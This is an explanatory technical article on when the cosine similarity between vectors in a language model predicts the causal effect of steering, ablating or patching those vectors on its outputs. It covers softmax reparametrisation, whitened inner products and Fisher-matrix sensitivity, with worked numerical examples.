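# When geometric similarity in embedding space misleads about causal effect on outputs

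## Two ways to ask whether vectors are alike

Language models represent words, and many of the concepts they learn in training, as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long, that can be pictured as arrows. Researchers compare vectors by the angle between them, and words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. To test whether vectors that point the same way also have the same effect on the model's output, researchers can change a vector inside the model and observe how the output changes. Sometimes the effects match, but sometimes the angle is a very poor predictor, so researchers need to know when they can rely on it.

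A small example shows how geometric similarity can mislead. Suppose a model must complete "The capital of France is" with either Paris or Rome, and it scores both answers from a vector with two entries. The score for Paris is the sum of the entries, and the score for Rome is the first entry minus the second. The vector (10, 0.5) gives Paris 10.5 and Rome 9.5, so the model answers Paris. Two possible replacements, (10, 1.5) and (10, −0.5), are about 11 degrees apart, and each is less than 6 degrees from the original. The model still answers Paris with (10, 1.5), but it answers Rome with (10, −0.5). The vectors point in similar directions because they share a large first entry, but that entry raises both scores equally, so the answer depends only on the small second entry.

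Real models also behave like this, though less starkly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeats an earlier experiment on the language model GPT-2. The experiment replaced one of the model's internal vectors with either an approximation from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds a vector as a sum of a few learned directions) or a random point at the same distance from the original. The approximation changed the model's predictions significantly more. The gap generally narrowed when the random points matched the spread of the model's own vectors, by an amount that depended on the layer, so the approximation may not be unusually damaging. Distance alone was still a poor predictor of a replacement's effect.

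### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the token "France" it looks up an embedding, a vector that training has fixed. The embedding starts off the residual stream at that position: the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, layer ℓ performs the update

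h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since each layer adds its output to the stream, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. By the time the model predicts the word after "is", attention has carried information about France to that last position.

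After the final layer L the model rescales the vector (a normalisation step, written N) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The product gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

z_t = u_t · N(h_L)

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit does not change the probabilities, which is why the first entry of the Paris–Rome vector was irrelevant. If the Paris logit is 1 higher than the Rome logit, Paris has a probability of 73%, whatever the two logits are.

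A token has two vectors, an embedding used at the input and an unembedding row used at the output. Some models use the same table for both, but many do not, so anyone who claims that two tokens are close should say which vectors they compared.

### Measuring without touching the model

A static measure needs only the weights, or a record of the activations (the internal vectors that arise as the model processes a text). The two commonest are the dot product and the cosine:

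a · b = Σ_i a_i b_i

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposites. The two measures can disagree about which vector is more like a. For example, if a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (30, 0), then c has the larger dot product with a (90, against 24 for b), but b has the larger cosine (0.96, against 0.6 for c).

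Cosine similarity ignores length, although a longer vector shifts the residual stream further when added to it. The dot product keeps length but mixes it with angle, so a very long vector can score highly against many others. Both measures are symmetric, so a is as similar to b as b is to a. Neither accounts for the layers that later process the vectors.

A cosine is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) points out that two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a value of 0.12 is a weak but real signal. Much larger values can still come from incidental features of the data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares directions for different emotions in a speech model and attributes roughly a third of their apparent similarity to the same speakers having recorded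 all of the emotions.

The logit lens is a static measure of another kind. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a vector from some intermediate layer,

z_t(ℓ) = u_t · N(h_ℓ)

and so gives a list of the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped there. This assumes that layer ℓ already stores concepts along the directions they will have at the output, an assumption that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) considers safe only for the last layers.

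### Changing something and watching the output

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight. Its causal effect is the difference between the output with the change and the output without it.

The simplest intervention replaces a token in the prompt. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tells a model that it loves a certain number and then has it complete a sentence about its favourite animal. Changing only the number shows how much it affects the score of an animal such as "owl".

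Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream without changing the prompt. The activation h becomes h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually obtain v by averaging activations over two sets of prompts and subtracting one mean from the other. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, takes the mean activation over 15 prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, and subtracts the mean over 15 prompts with no demonstrations.

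Ablating a direction v of length 1 sets the component of h along v to zero: h′ = h − (v · h)v. Later layers can write that component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a direction at all 80 layers of a model. As a control, the experimenters removed a random direction in the same way. This had almost no effect: the behaviour under study appeared in 19 of 50 responses, compared with 21 without any removal, and in a second test the count was 23 in both cases. With a sparse autoencoder, one can instead ablate a single feature, one unit of its learned dictionary, by subtracting its contribution. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the feature's effect on a given input as the output after this subtraction minus the output before it.

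Steering adds a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary for that behaviour. A direction may pass one test and fail the other.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Velmurugan runs the model on two prompts that name different numbers, copies the vector at the final position from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient) at the same depth, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the animal scores follow the donor's number, the copied vector controlled the answer from that depth on. An advantage of this method is that the model itself produced the inserted vector, whereas a steered activation may be unlike anything that arises in normal use.

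### What counts as an effect

The size of an effect depends a good deal on what one measures. The Paris–Rome model gives the following figures:

| Final vector | Cosine with original | Logits (Paris, Rome) | Probability of Paris | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.5), original | 1 | 10.5, 9.5 | 73% | 0 |
| (10, 1.5) | 0.995 | 11.5, 8.5 | 95% | 0.27 |
| (10, −0.5) | 0.995 | 9.5, 10.5 | 27% | 0.46 |

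Both replacements move the gap between the two logits by 2, in opposite directions. The changes in probability differ, at 22 and 46 percentage points, because the softmax squeezes changes near 0% and 100%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the last column, Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t), compares the whole distribution before the intervention (p) with the one after it (q). It is zero when nothing has changed, and it measures how far the predictions have moved but not in which direction.

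KL divergence is therefore a natural measure of side effects. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) average it over neutral sentences and compare steering directions only when these averages are equal, so that no direction scores better just because it disturbs the model more. To measure the effect on a concept, one can add up the probabilities of the tokens that express it, as Shafran and Geva (2026) do in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. For refusal, these tokens would include "cannot" and "won't".

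Behaviour that unfolds over a whole response needs a rating. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to score each response for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. These ratings are coarse but not arbitrary. Random steering vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, while the median side effect that passed the paper's significance test was between 0.20 and 0.25. A judge from a different model family largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

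### Why the angle should be informative

The argument for relying on angles depends on the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues define it, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. The projection φ · h measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers some concepts, and a strong version, which covers all of them. In both versions, the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to control it, so a second vector close to φ should give nearly the same measurements and have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

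This last inference has a premise that is easy to miss. Let v and w be vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them. One can always write

w = cos θ · v + sin θ · r

where r also has length 1 and is at right angles to v. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the effect of w is cos θ times the effect of v, plus sin θ times the effect of r. At a cosine of 0.98 the weight on r is only 0.2. So w will act much like v, unless the model happens to be several times more sensitive to r than to v. (The Jacobian of the later layers, their matrix of first derivatives, records these sensitivities.) In the Paris–Rome model the premise fails completely, since the part that the vectors share has no effect on the answer at all.

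At the end of a transformer, a static measure of geometry gives the causal effect exactly. The logit is a dot product, so adding αv to the normalised final vector raises token t's logit by α(u_t · v). *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that next-word prediction shapes the residual stream entirely through what this readout can resolve at each step. One might therefore expect training to arrange vectors so that angles reflect differences in output, at least in layers close to the readout. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in late layers, activations separated by small angles do yield similar output distributions, and intervening on the angles gives selective control over predictions. Early layers also have an orderly geometry, but the same interventions do not give that control there.

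Steering experiments provide supporting evidence. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the individual activation differences that go into a steering vector point in a similar direction to their average. That result concerns consistency within one vector, however, rather than similarity between two. The speech model provides more direct evidence. Its anger direction has a cosine of 0.65 with an anger direction built from other speakers and 0.60 with surprise. For sadness, the cosine with the matching emotion is 0.58 higher than with the nearest other emotion. The size of this gap, which can be computed before generating any audio, separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from one influential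 feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and finds features in neighbouring layers with similar vectors and similar steering effects. Both similarities fade with distance from layer 28, so distance alone might explain the pattern, but adding the original feature's vector at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, agree that geometry should matter but question whether it should be Euclidean. They want two vectors to count as close when they produce similar outputs, and they see little reason to expect straight-line distance to reflect this. Barez and colleagues, who also list concepts that models store nonlinearly, regard the linear hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings. That seems fair, and it makes the angle between two vectors a reasonable first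 guess at how similar their effects are, though a much better one near the output than far from it.

### Three ways to be misled

Vectors that are close together can have different effects, as in the Paris–Rome replacements. This can happen wherever the model is far more sensitive to the part in which two vectors differ than to the part they share. Sparse autoencoders can fail in a related way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) observes that a learned direction may match the true one exactly, yet the autoencoder never activates it when the feature is present.

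Distant vectors can have the same effect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two directions at right angles can produce identical changes in the output when later layers map them to the same point. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in two models. For each of five traits, such as formality and sentiment, they extracted two steering vectors per model, one from the difference between mean activations and the other from the direction of greatest variation. The cosines within these pairs ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the resulting texts differed on the trait by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that both do very little would also give this result, so it is persuasive only to the extent that each vector changes the trait on its own.

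Finally, the effect can be the opposite of the one expected. Sometimes this is because of a sign error. Studies that match features often ignore the sign of the cosine, which is harmless for matching, but a steering experiment that does the same may push the wrong way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports such a bug in its own code. Reversals also occur without this error. Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in four model families and found that a direction that promotes its concept in one context can suppress it in another. Ong and colleagues found reversals between pairs of behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, another of Google's open models, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between the two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot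 have predicted both results.

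## Why one set of predictions allows many different cosines

The comparisons so far took a model's vectors as given and tested whether the angles between them predict effects. But a model's predictions may not determine those angles, because two models can produce the same output for every input and still have very different cosines between their vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for recommender systems, where the algebra is simple enough to solve exactly. Much of the argument carries over to the last step of a language model.

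### Rescaling a recommender

A recommender of the kind they study gives every user and every item (a film, say) a vector, and predicts how much the user will like the item from the dot product of the two. Training starts from a table X of which users consumed which items, and looks for matrices A and B such that X ≈ XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Now multiply A by a diagonal matrix D and B by its inverse:

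(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

This stretches or shrinks each coordinate of the user vectors and does the reverse to the item vectors. No prediction changes, but the cosines do, because they depend on how heavily each coordinate counts. Suppose that two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that a user has the vector (2, 1):

| Version | Film vectors | User vector | Predicted scores | Cosine between films |
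|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3, 1 | 0 |
| Films' first coordinate × 3 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3, 1 | 0.8 |
| Films' second coordinate × 3 | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3, 1 | −0.8 |

Stretching the films' first coordinate by a factor s gives them a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1 depending on s. Cosines between users change in the opposite direction. When the films have a cosine of 0.8, two users who also started at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of −0.8.

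Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the prediction error to discourage extreme solutions. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives, in which ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective penalises only the product ABᵀ. Rescaling by D does not change the product, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution, and the one the software returns is arbitrary. The second objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Multiplying an item coordinate by 3 and dividing the matching user coordinate by 3 multiplies the first coordinate's share of the penalty by 9 and divides the second's by 9. If both shares started at 2, their sum rises from 4 to about 18.2. The sum is smallest when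 the two shares are equal, which fixes the scale of every coordinate. The solutions can then differ only by a rotation, which does not affect cosines.

Even when training determines the cosines uniquely, they may not measure similarity well. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second penalty gives the best cosines, and they also cite earlier work in which models trained with the first penalty predicted new data better.

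Under the first penalty, if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Less extreme choices of D also change which items look alike. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, trained vectors with 50 coordinates, and found that three ordinary rescalings of the same solution gave very different similarities between items. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to check real data against.

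Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If training holds every item vector at length 1, a rescaling that changes the lengths is no longer a solution. Normalising after training does not help, because training has already fixed some D. The proof's conclusion is slightly too strong, because some rescalings keep the lengths at 1 and still change the cosine. For example, if the two films above start at length 1, multiplying their coordinates by √1.5 and √0.5 keeps them at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Having at least as many items as coordinates normally rules out such rescalings, so the reply seems right for diagonal rescalings. It applies to models that normalise their vectors during training, as many sentence encoders do. A standard language model does not normalise its unembedding rows,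 and Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains for deep networks and for models trained on plain dot products.

### The same freedom in the softmax

A language model's last step is also a product of two factors. Write h for the final vector after normalisation, so that token t has the logit u_t · h. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can take any invertible matrix S and any vector c and replace

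u_t → S u_t + c

h → (S⁻¹)ᵀ h

The new logit is u_t · h + c · (S⁻¹)ᵀh. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. S can stretch the coordinates unequally, as D does, or rotate or shear the space. Cosines between rows are guaranteed to stay the same only if c is zero and S is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

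The shift c alone can greatly change the cosine between two unembedding rows. In the Paris–Rome model, the rows are (1, 1) for Paris and (1, −1) for Rome, with a cosine of 0. Adding (9, 0) to both rows gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. Subtracting (1, 0) from both original rows gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. All three versions have the same gap between the two logits and therefore the same probabilities.

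The effect of an intervention does survive these changes. A steering vector v added to h transforms as h does, so it moves the gap between tokens s and t by (u_s − u_t) · v in every version of the model. This quantity pairs a difference between rows with a hidden vector, and the two transformations cancel. A cosine between two rows, or between two steering vectors, has no such cancellation. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) traces the Steck result to this same cause and recommends relying on quantities that no invertible change of coordinates can alter. (This freedom is separate from the non-uniqueness of steering vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath found, which arises within a single model whose coordinates stay fixed.)

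The cosine between a steering vector and a linear probe also depends on a choice of inner product. A linear probe is a vector w chosen so that w · h measures some property, and under a change of coordinates it transforms as the unembedding rows do. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that without a chosen inner product, no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to take their cosine without noticing the choice.

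### What training settles

One could object that a researcher works with a single trained model rather than the whole family of equivalent models, and that normalisation layers, weight decay or the optimiser may have favoured particular coordinates during training.

The architecture rules out a general S, which would require an extra matrix that a standard transformer does not contain. But in many models the final normalisation ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains allow the same kind of rescaling as the recommender's D. Dividing one gain by 3 and multiplying the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 3 leaves every output the same, provided that the model does not also use that matrix for its input embeddings.

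Attention layers allow further changes that leave the predictions the same. They compare a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others by dot product, and any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys. Yao and colleagues note that this makes cosines between keys arbitrary but does not affect cosines in the residual stream. The usual method of encoding word positions restricts these changes but still allows some. The paper's example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. This shows that the cosines do not explain the computation, not that KeyDiff works badly.

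Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, resembles the second regulariser and can fix a scale that the architecture leaves free. That scale depends on the penalty, not on meaning. Different layers may also be regularised differently, so Steck and colleagues expect the cosines of deep models to be at least as opaque as those of their linear models.

The optimiser may narrow the range of cosines that the predictions allow. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model text as the result of hidden yes-or-no concepts. For a simplified part of the training problem, they prove that gradient descent turns all the vector differences for one concept (king to queen, man to woman) towards a single direction, and aligns the hidden vectors with the unembedding rows. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines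 between such differences were 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the alignment was weaker but still visible, and differences for unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles. However, the simulations also produced nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that depended on each other, so a cosine near 0 was not a sign of independence.

The benefit also seems to vary between models. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most independent concepts in LLaMA-2 were at right angles when measured with ordinary cosines. In Gemma-2B, which uses the same table for input and output, ordinary cosines did not capture the concepts' meanings.

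The objection therefore supports using cosine to measure one particular model, and that measurement may be informative, but it does not show that the cosine is a property of the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a single trained model is a fact about that model, but they ask anyone who draws a wider conclusion to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. Even a cosine that stayed consistent across seeds and runs might reflect a stable tendency of the optimiser, so one would still have to measure whether it predicts a causal effect on outputs.

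### An inner product for independent concepts

Park and colleagues propose choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, instead of accepting the one training produced. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot, because a word cannot be changed from English to both languages at once. An inner product that meets this requirement is called a causal inner product.

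Finding one directly would mean listing a great many concepts. They assume instead that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on an independent one. If a causal inner product exists, and there are enough independent concepts to span the space, this assumption leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. The assumption does not pick out a single answer. One positive number per dimension remains free, and they set them all to 1, saying that they have no principle for choosing.

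Σ⁻¹ discounts directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot and amplifies those in which it varies little, an operation called whitening. In a vocabulary of four words, king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1), the gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders. The ordinary cosine between these two differences is 0.71. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), so their causal inner product is exactly 0.

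This measure also avoids the rescaling problem. If S transforms the rows, Σ becomes SΣSᵀ, and the factors of S cancel in the formula. The shift c affects neither the covariance nor the differences between rows. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses a similar formula to compare separately trained encoders. It adds that the invariance is exact only without shrinkage, a common adjustment that stabilises an estimated covariance.

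There is a direct link to intervention as well. If g is the direction for a concept among the unembedding rows, Park and colleagues steer with Σ⁻¹g. Adding α times this vector to h changes the gap between "queen" and "king" by

α (u_queen − u_king)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g

which is α times a causal inner product. So at the last layer the new measure does more than correlate with an effect: it is the effect, on the logits, of one particular kind of steering.

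They tested the proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and four language pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The relation of a thing to its part did not seem to have a consistent direction. The causal inner product also reduced the high ordinary cosines between the direction from common to rare words and many concepts that it should be independent of. It still worked in Gemma-2B, where ordinary cosines failed.

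The steering test used 15 prompts that call for the word "king". Adding the gender direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The top prediction became "queen" after "Long live the" and "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". The shifts in log-odds follow from the inner products by the formula above, so they are better seen as a check on the calculation than as separate evidence. Park and colleagues observe in their 2026 work on softmax geometry that stable log-odds between two tokens do not guarantee stable probabilities, since other tokens can gain or lose probability.

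*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 28 contrasts among eight languages in three newer models. Most pairs of contrasts that did not share a language were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Steering shifted the log-odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

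### Does whitening find structure or create it?

The four-word example hints at the main criticism. Its answer is 0 for any gender difference and any language difference that are not parallel, so the 0 reflects the balanced design of the vocabulary, not anything a model has learned.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, make this case for real models, mainly against a follow-up paper that applied the causal inner product to hierarchies such as animal and mammal. Using the original code, they found that words for joy spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to be negative. Made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", looked just as orthogonal as real ones, and so did concepts in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. If a model had at least as many dimensions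 as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. Real models have fewer dimensions, but unrelated directions in them are still close to orthogonal.

The criticism removes most of the evidential value of near-zero inner products, but the invariance and the formula for steering still hold. Marinov and colleagues accept the criticism and base their argument on the exceptions, which align with language families. A purely random effect would not produce that alignment.

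Another test of the idea is whether the particular directions in Σ matter. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to carry concept directions from one language to another by whitening both spaces and rotating one onto the other. As a control, they whitened with fake covariance matrices that kept the real amounts of variance but assigned them to random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening beat it in 51.0%, a difference well within chance. The real directions therefore did not help on this task, though Park and colleagues had not proposed the inner product for it.

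*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a result more favourable to whitening. Sparse autoencoders trained on the unembedding matrix without whitening learned features with no coherent meaning. This is a good reason to whiten before looking for features, but only a control like the one in *Concepts Whisper* would show whether the causal argument explains the benefit or whitening helps just by evening out the variance.

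Even if the causal argument is right, Σ weights every token in the vocabulary equally, whatever the prompt. After "The capital of France is", the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" matters far more than the gap between two verb endings, and a measure of effect has to reflect this. The Fisher matrix does so by weighting tokens by their current probability.

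## How later layers decide which directions matter

Researchers usually steer in the middle of a model, where many layers still separate the changed vector from the softmax. Suppose they add αv to the activation h at such a layer, where v is a unit vector and α is the step size. If α is small, calculus gives the resulting changes in the logits and probabilities. It also gives a matrix that, unlike the cosine, measures how strongly the output responds to each direction.

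### From a small step to a change in the output

Write z for the list of all the logits. The Jacobian J has one row per token and one column per coordinate of h, and each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one coordinate grows. To first order, meaning that the later layers are treated as linear around h, the logits change by

Δz ≈ αJv

The softmax turns this into a change in the probabilities p:

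Δp ≈ FΔz ≈ αFJv, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the current probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the table of products of every pair of probabilities. For a single token t the formula becomes

Δp_t ≈ p_t (Δz_t − Σ_s p_s Δz_s)

so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its current probability.

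The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is zero for a step of zero and cannot be negative, so it has no first-order term. Its leading term is

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ F Δz ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

F is the Fisher matrix of the softmax, and G is the same matrix pulled back through the later layers to the point where the step was taken. G has one row and one column per coordinate of h. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that a quadratic form of this kind is a variance. Here, vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes Jv across tokens, weighted by current probability. It is zero for a direction that raises every logit equally, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

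In the Paris–Rome model, only the readout follows the vector, so J consists of the two unembedding rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1). At the original vector, G is diag(0, 0.79). Changing the first entry therefore has no effect, and the predicted KL divergence for changing the second entry by 1 is 0.39 in either direction. The true values were 0.27 in one direction and 0.46 in the other. For steps a tenth as long, the prediction is within about 3% of the true value in both directions.

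Now take a model in which G = diag(0.01, 100), and compare v = (1, 0) with w = (0.995, 0.0999). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.995. For α = 1 the predicted KL divergences are

v: ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005

w: ½ × (0.01 × 0.995² + 100 × 0.0999²) ≈ 0.5

The second vector changes the output about 100 times as much as the first, almost entirely because of its small second entry. Tilting v by 0.6 degrees, to a cosine of 0.99995, doubles its predicted effect. Low cosine similarity can also mislead. The vectors (0, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) have a cosine of only 0.32, but both have a predicted KL divergence of about 0.5 because they differ along a direction that barely affects the output.

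The value of vᵀGv also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible matrix S transforms the activations and the next layer undoes it, v becomes Sv and G becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀGS⁻¹, which leaves vᵀGv unchanged. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) builds on this property and checks the approximation. For small steps, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.95 to 1.22, across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models tested had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

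### How uneven real models are

The ratio between the most and least sensitive directions can be far larger than the 10,000 in the example. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and found ratios of 50 to 95 million. The best approximation to G that treats all directions alike was wrong by more than 97% at every layer studied.

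Shafran and Geva measured the same unevenness in four larger models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They calculated the effective number of sensitive directions as (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of G, which give the sensitivities along a set of perpendicular directions. If k directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, the count would be k. The median counts were 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the available dimensions. This count was between 8 and 13 in early layers and between 37 and 97 in late ones.

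Wang and colleagues found still fewer in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, between about 3 and 6. Their prompts probably explain much of the gap, because they kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of certain verbs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. When only a few tokens are plausible, only a few logit differences can matter, and F has little variance to pass back.

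These counts hold for one context at a time. Directions outside the sensitive set still have some effect, and so do random directions. Shafran and Geva found that √(vᵀGv) was 90% higher than for a random direction when v was the difference between the mean activations with and without a concept, and 38% higher when v came from a linear probe. Both methods therefore favour directions that the later layers use, but neither does so by a large factor.

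### Three conditions for promoting a concept

Like the KL divergence it predicts, vᵀGv is blind to where the predictions go, and it is the same for v and −v. To find out whether a step promotes a concept, Shafran and Geva mark the concept's tokens with a vector r, which has a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. The concept's total probability is then r · p, and its change is

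r · Δp ≈ α rᵀFJv = α Cov_p(r, Jv)

where Cov_p is the covariance across the vocabulary, weighted by current probability. Any covariance is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so this equals

α × σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

They name the last three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment:

- Capacity is the square root of vᵀGv, the amount by which the direction can move the output at all.
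- Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability m, and equals √(m(1 − m)). It is 0.5 when m is 50%, about 0.1 when m is 1% and 0.03 when m is 0.1%. It also falls towards zero as m approaches 100%, when there is little left to gain.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

These factors can work against each other, as they do in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Shafran and Geva applied the same direction for "green" at each position in turn and calculated its effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Responsiveness is the same at every position because the predicted position does not change. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. As a result, the first-order effect was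 3.2 times as large at the earlier word. Because the vector was identical at both positions, its properties alone could not have predicted this difference.

In a larger test, they used all 50 of their concepts, which range from expressions of trust to geographic locations. A language model wrote sentences with and without each concept, and the tokens that appeared only in the sentences with the concept became its tokens. They steered with the mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When only capacity was low, the concept gained 84% less probability than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it gained 95% less. When all three were low, steering had almost no effect. The reversals mentioned earlier, in which a direction suppressed its own concept, occurred when alignment was low.

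The pattern follows from the formula, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. The test shows that the pattern also holds for real interventions, which are not infinitely small. The percentages partly depend on how widely each factor varies in ordinary text, so they do not rank the factors by importance in general.

A second experiment is more convincing because it uses the formula to choose in advance which positions to steer. While the model wrote up to 50 tokens, Shafran and Geva steered only a quarter of the positions at each step. They measured the results with a steering score that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Compared with choosing positions at random, choosing those with the highest predicted effect raised the score in 19 of 20 settings. The average gain was 44%. Choosing those with the lowest predicted effect reduced the score by 16%.

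As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions gave the same pattern, so this limit seems to come mainly from the context. The limit is loose, though, because the top 2.5% of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 2,500 tokens.

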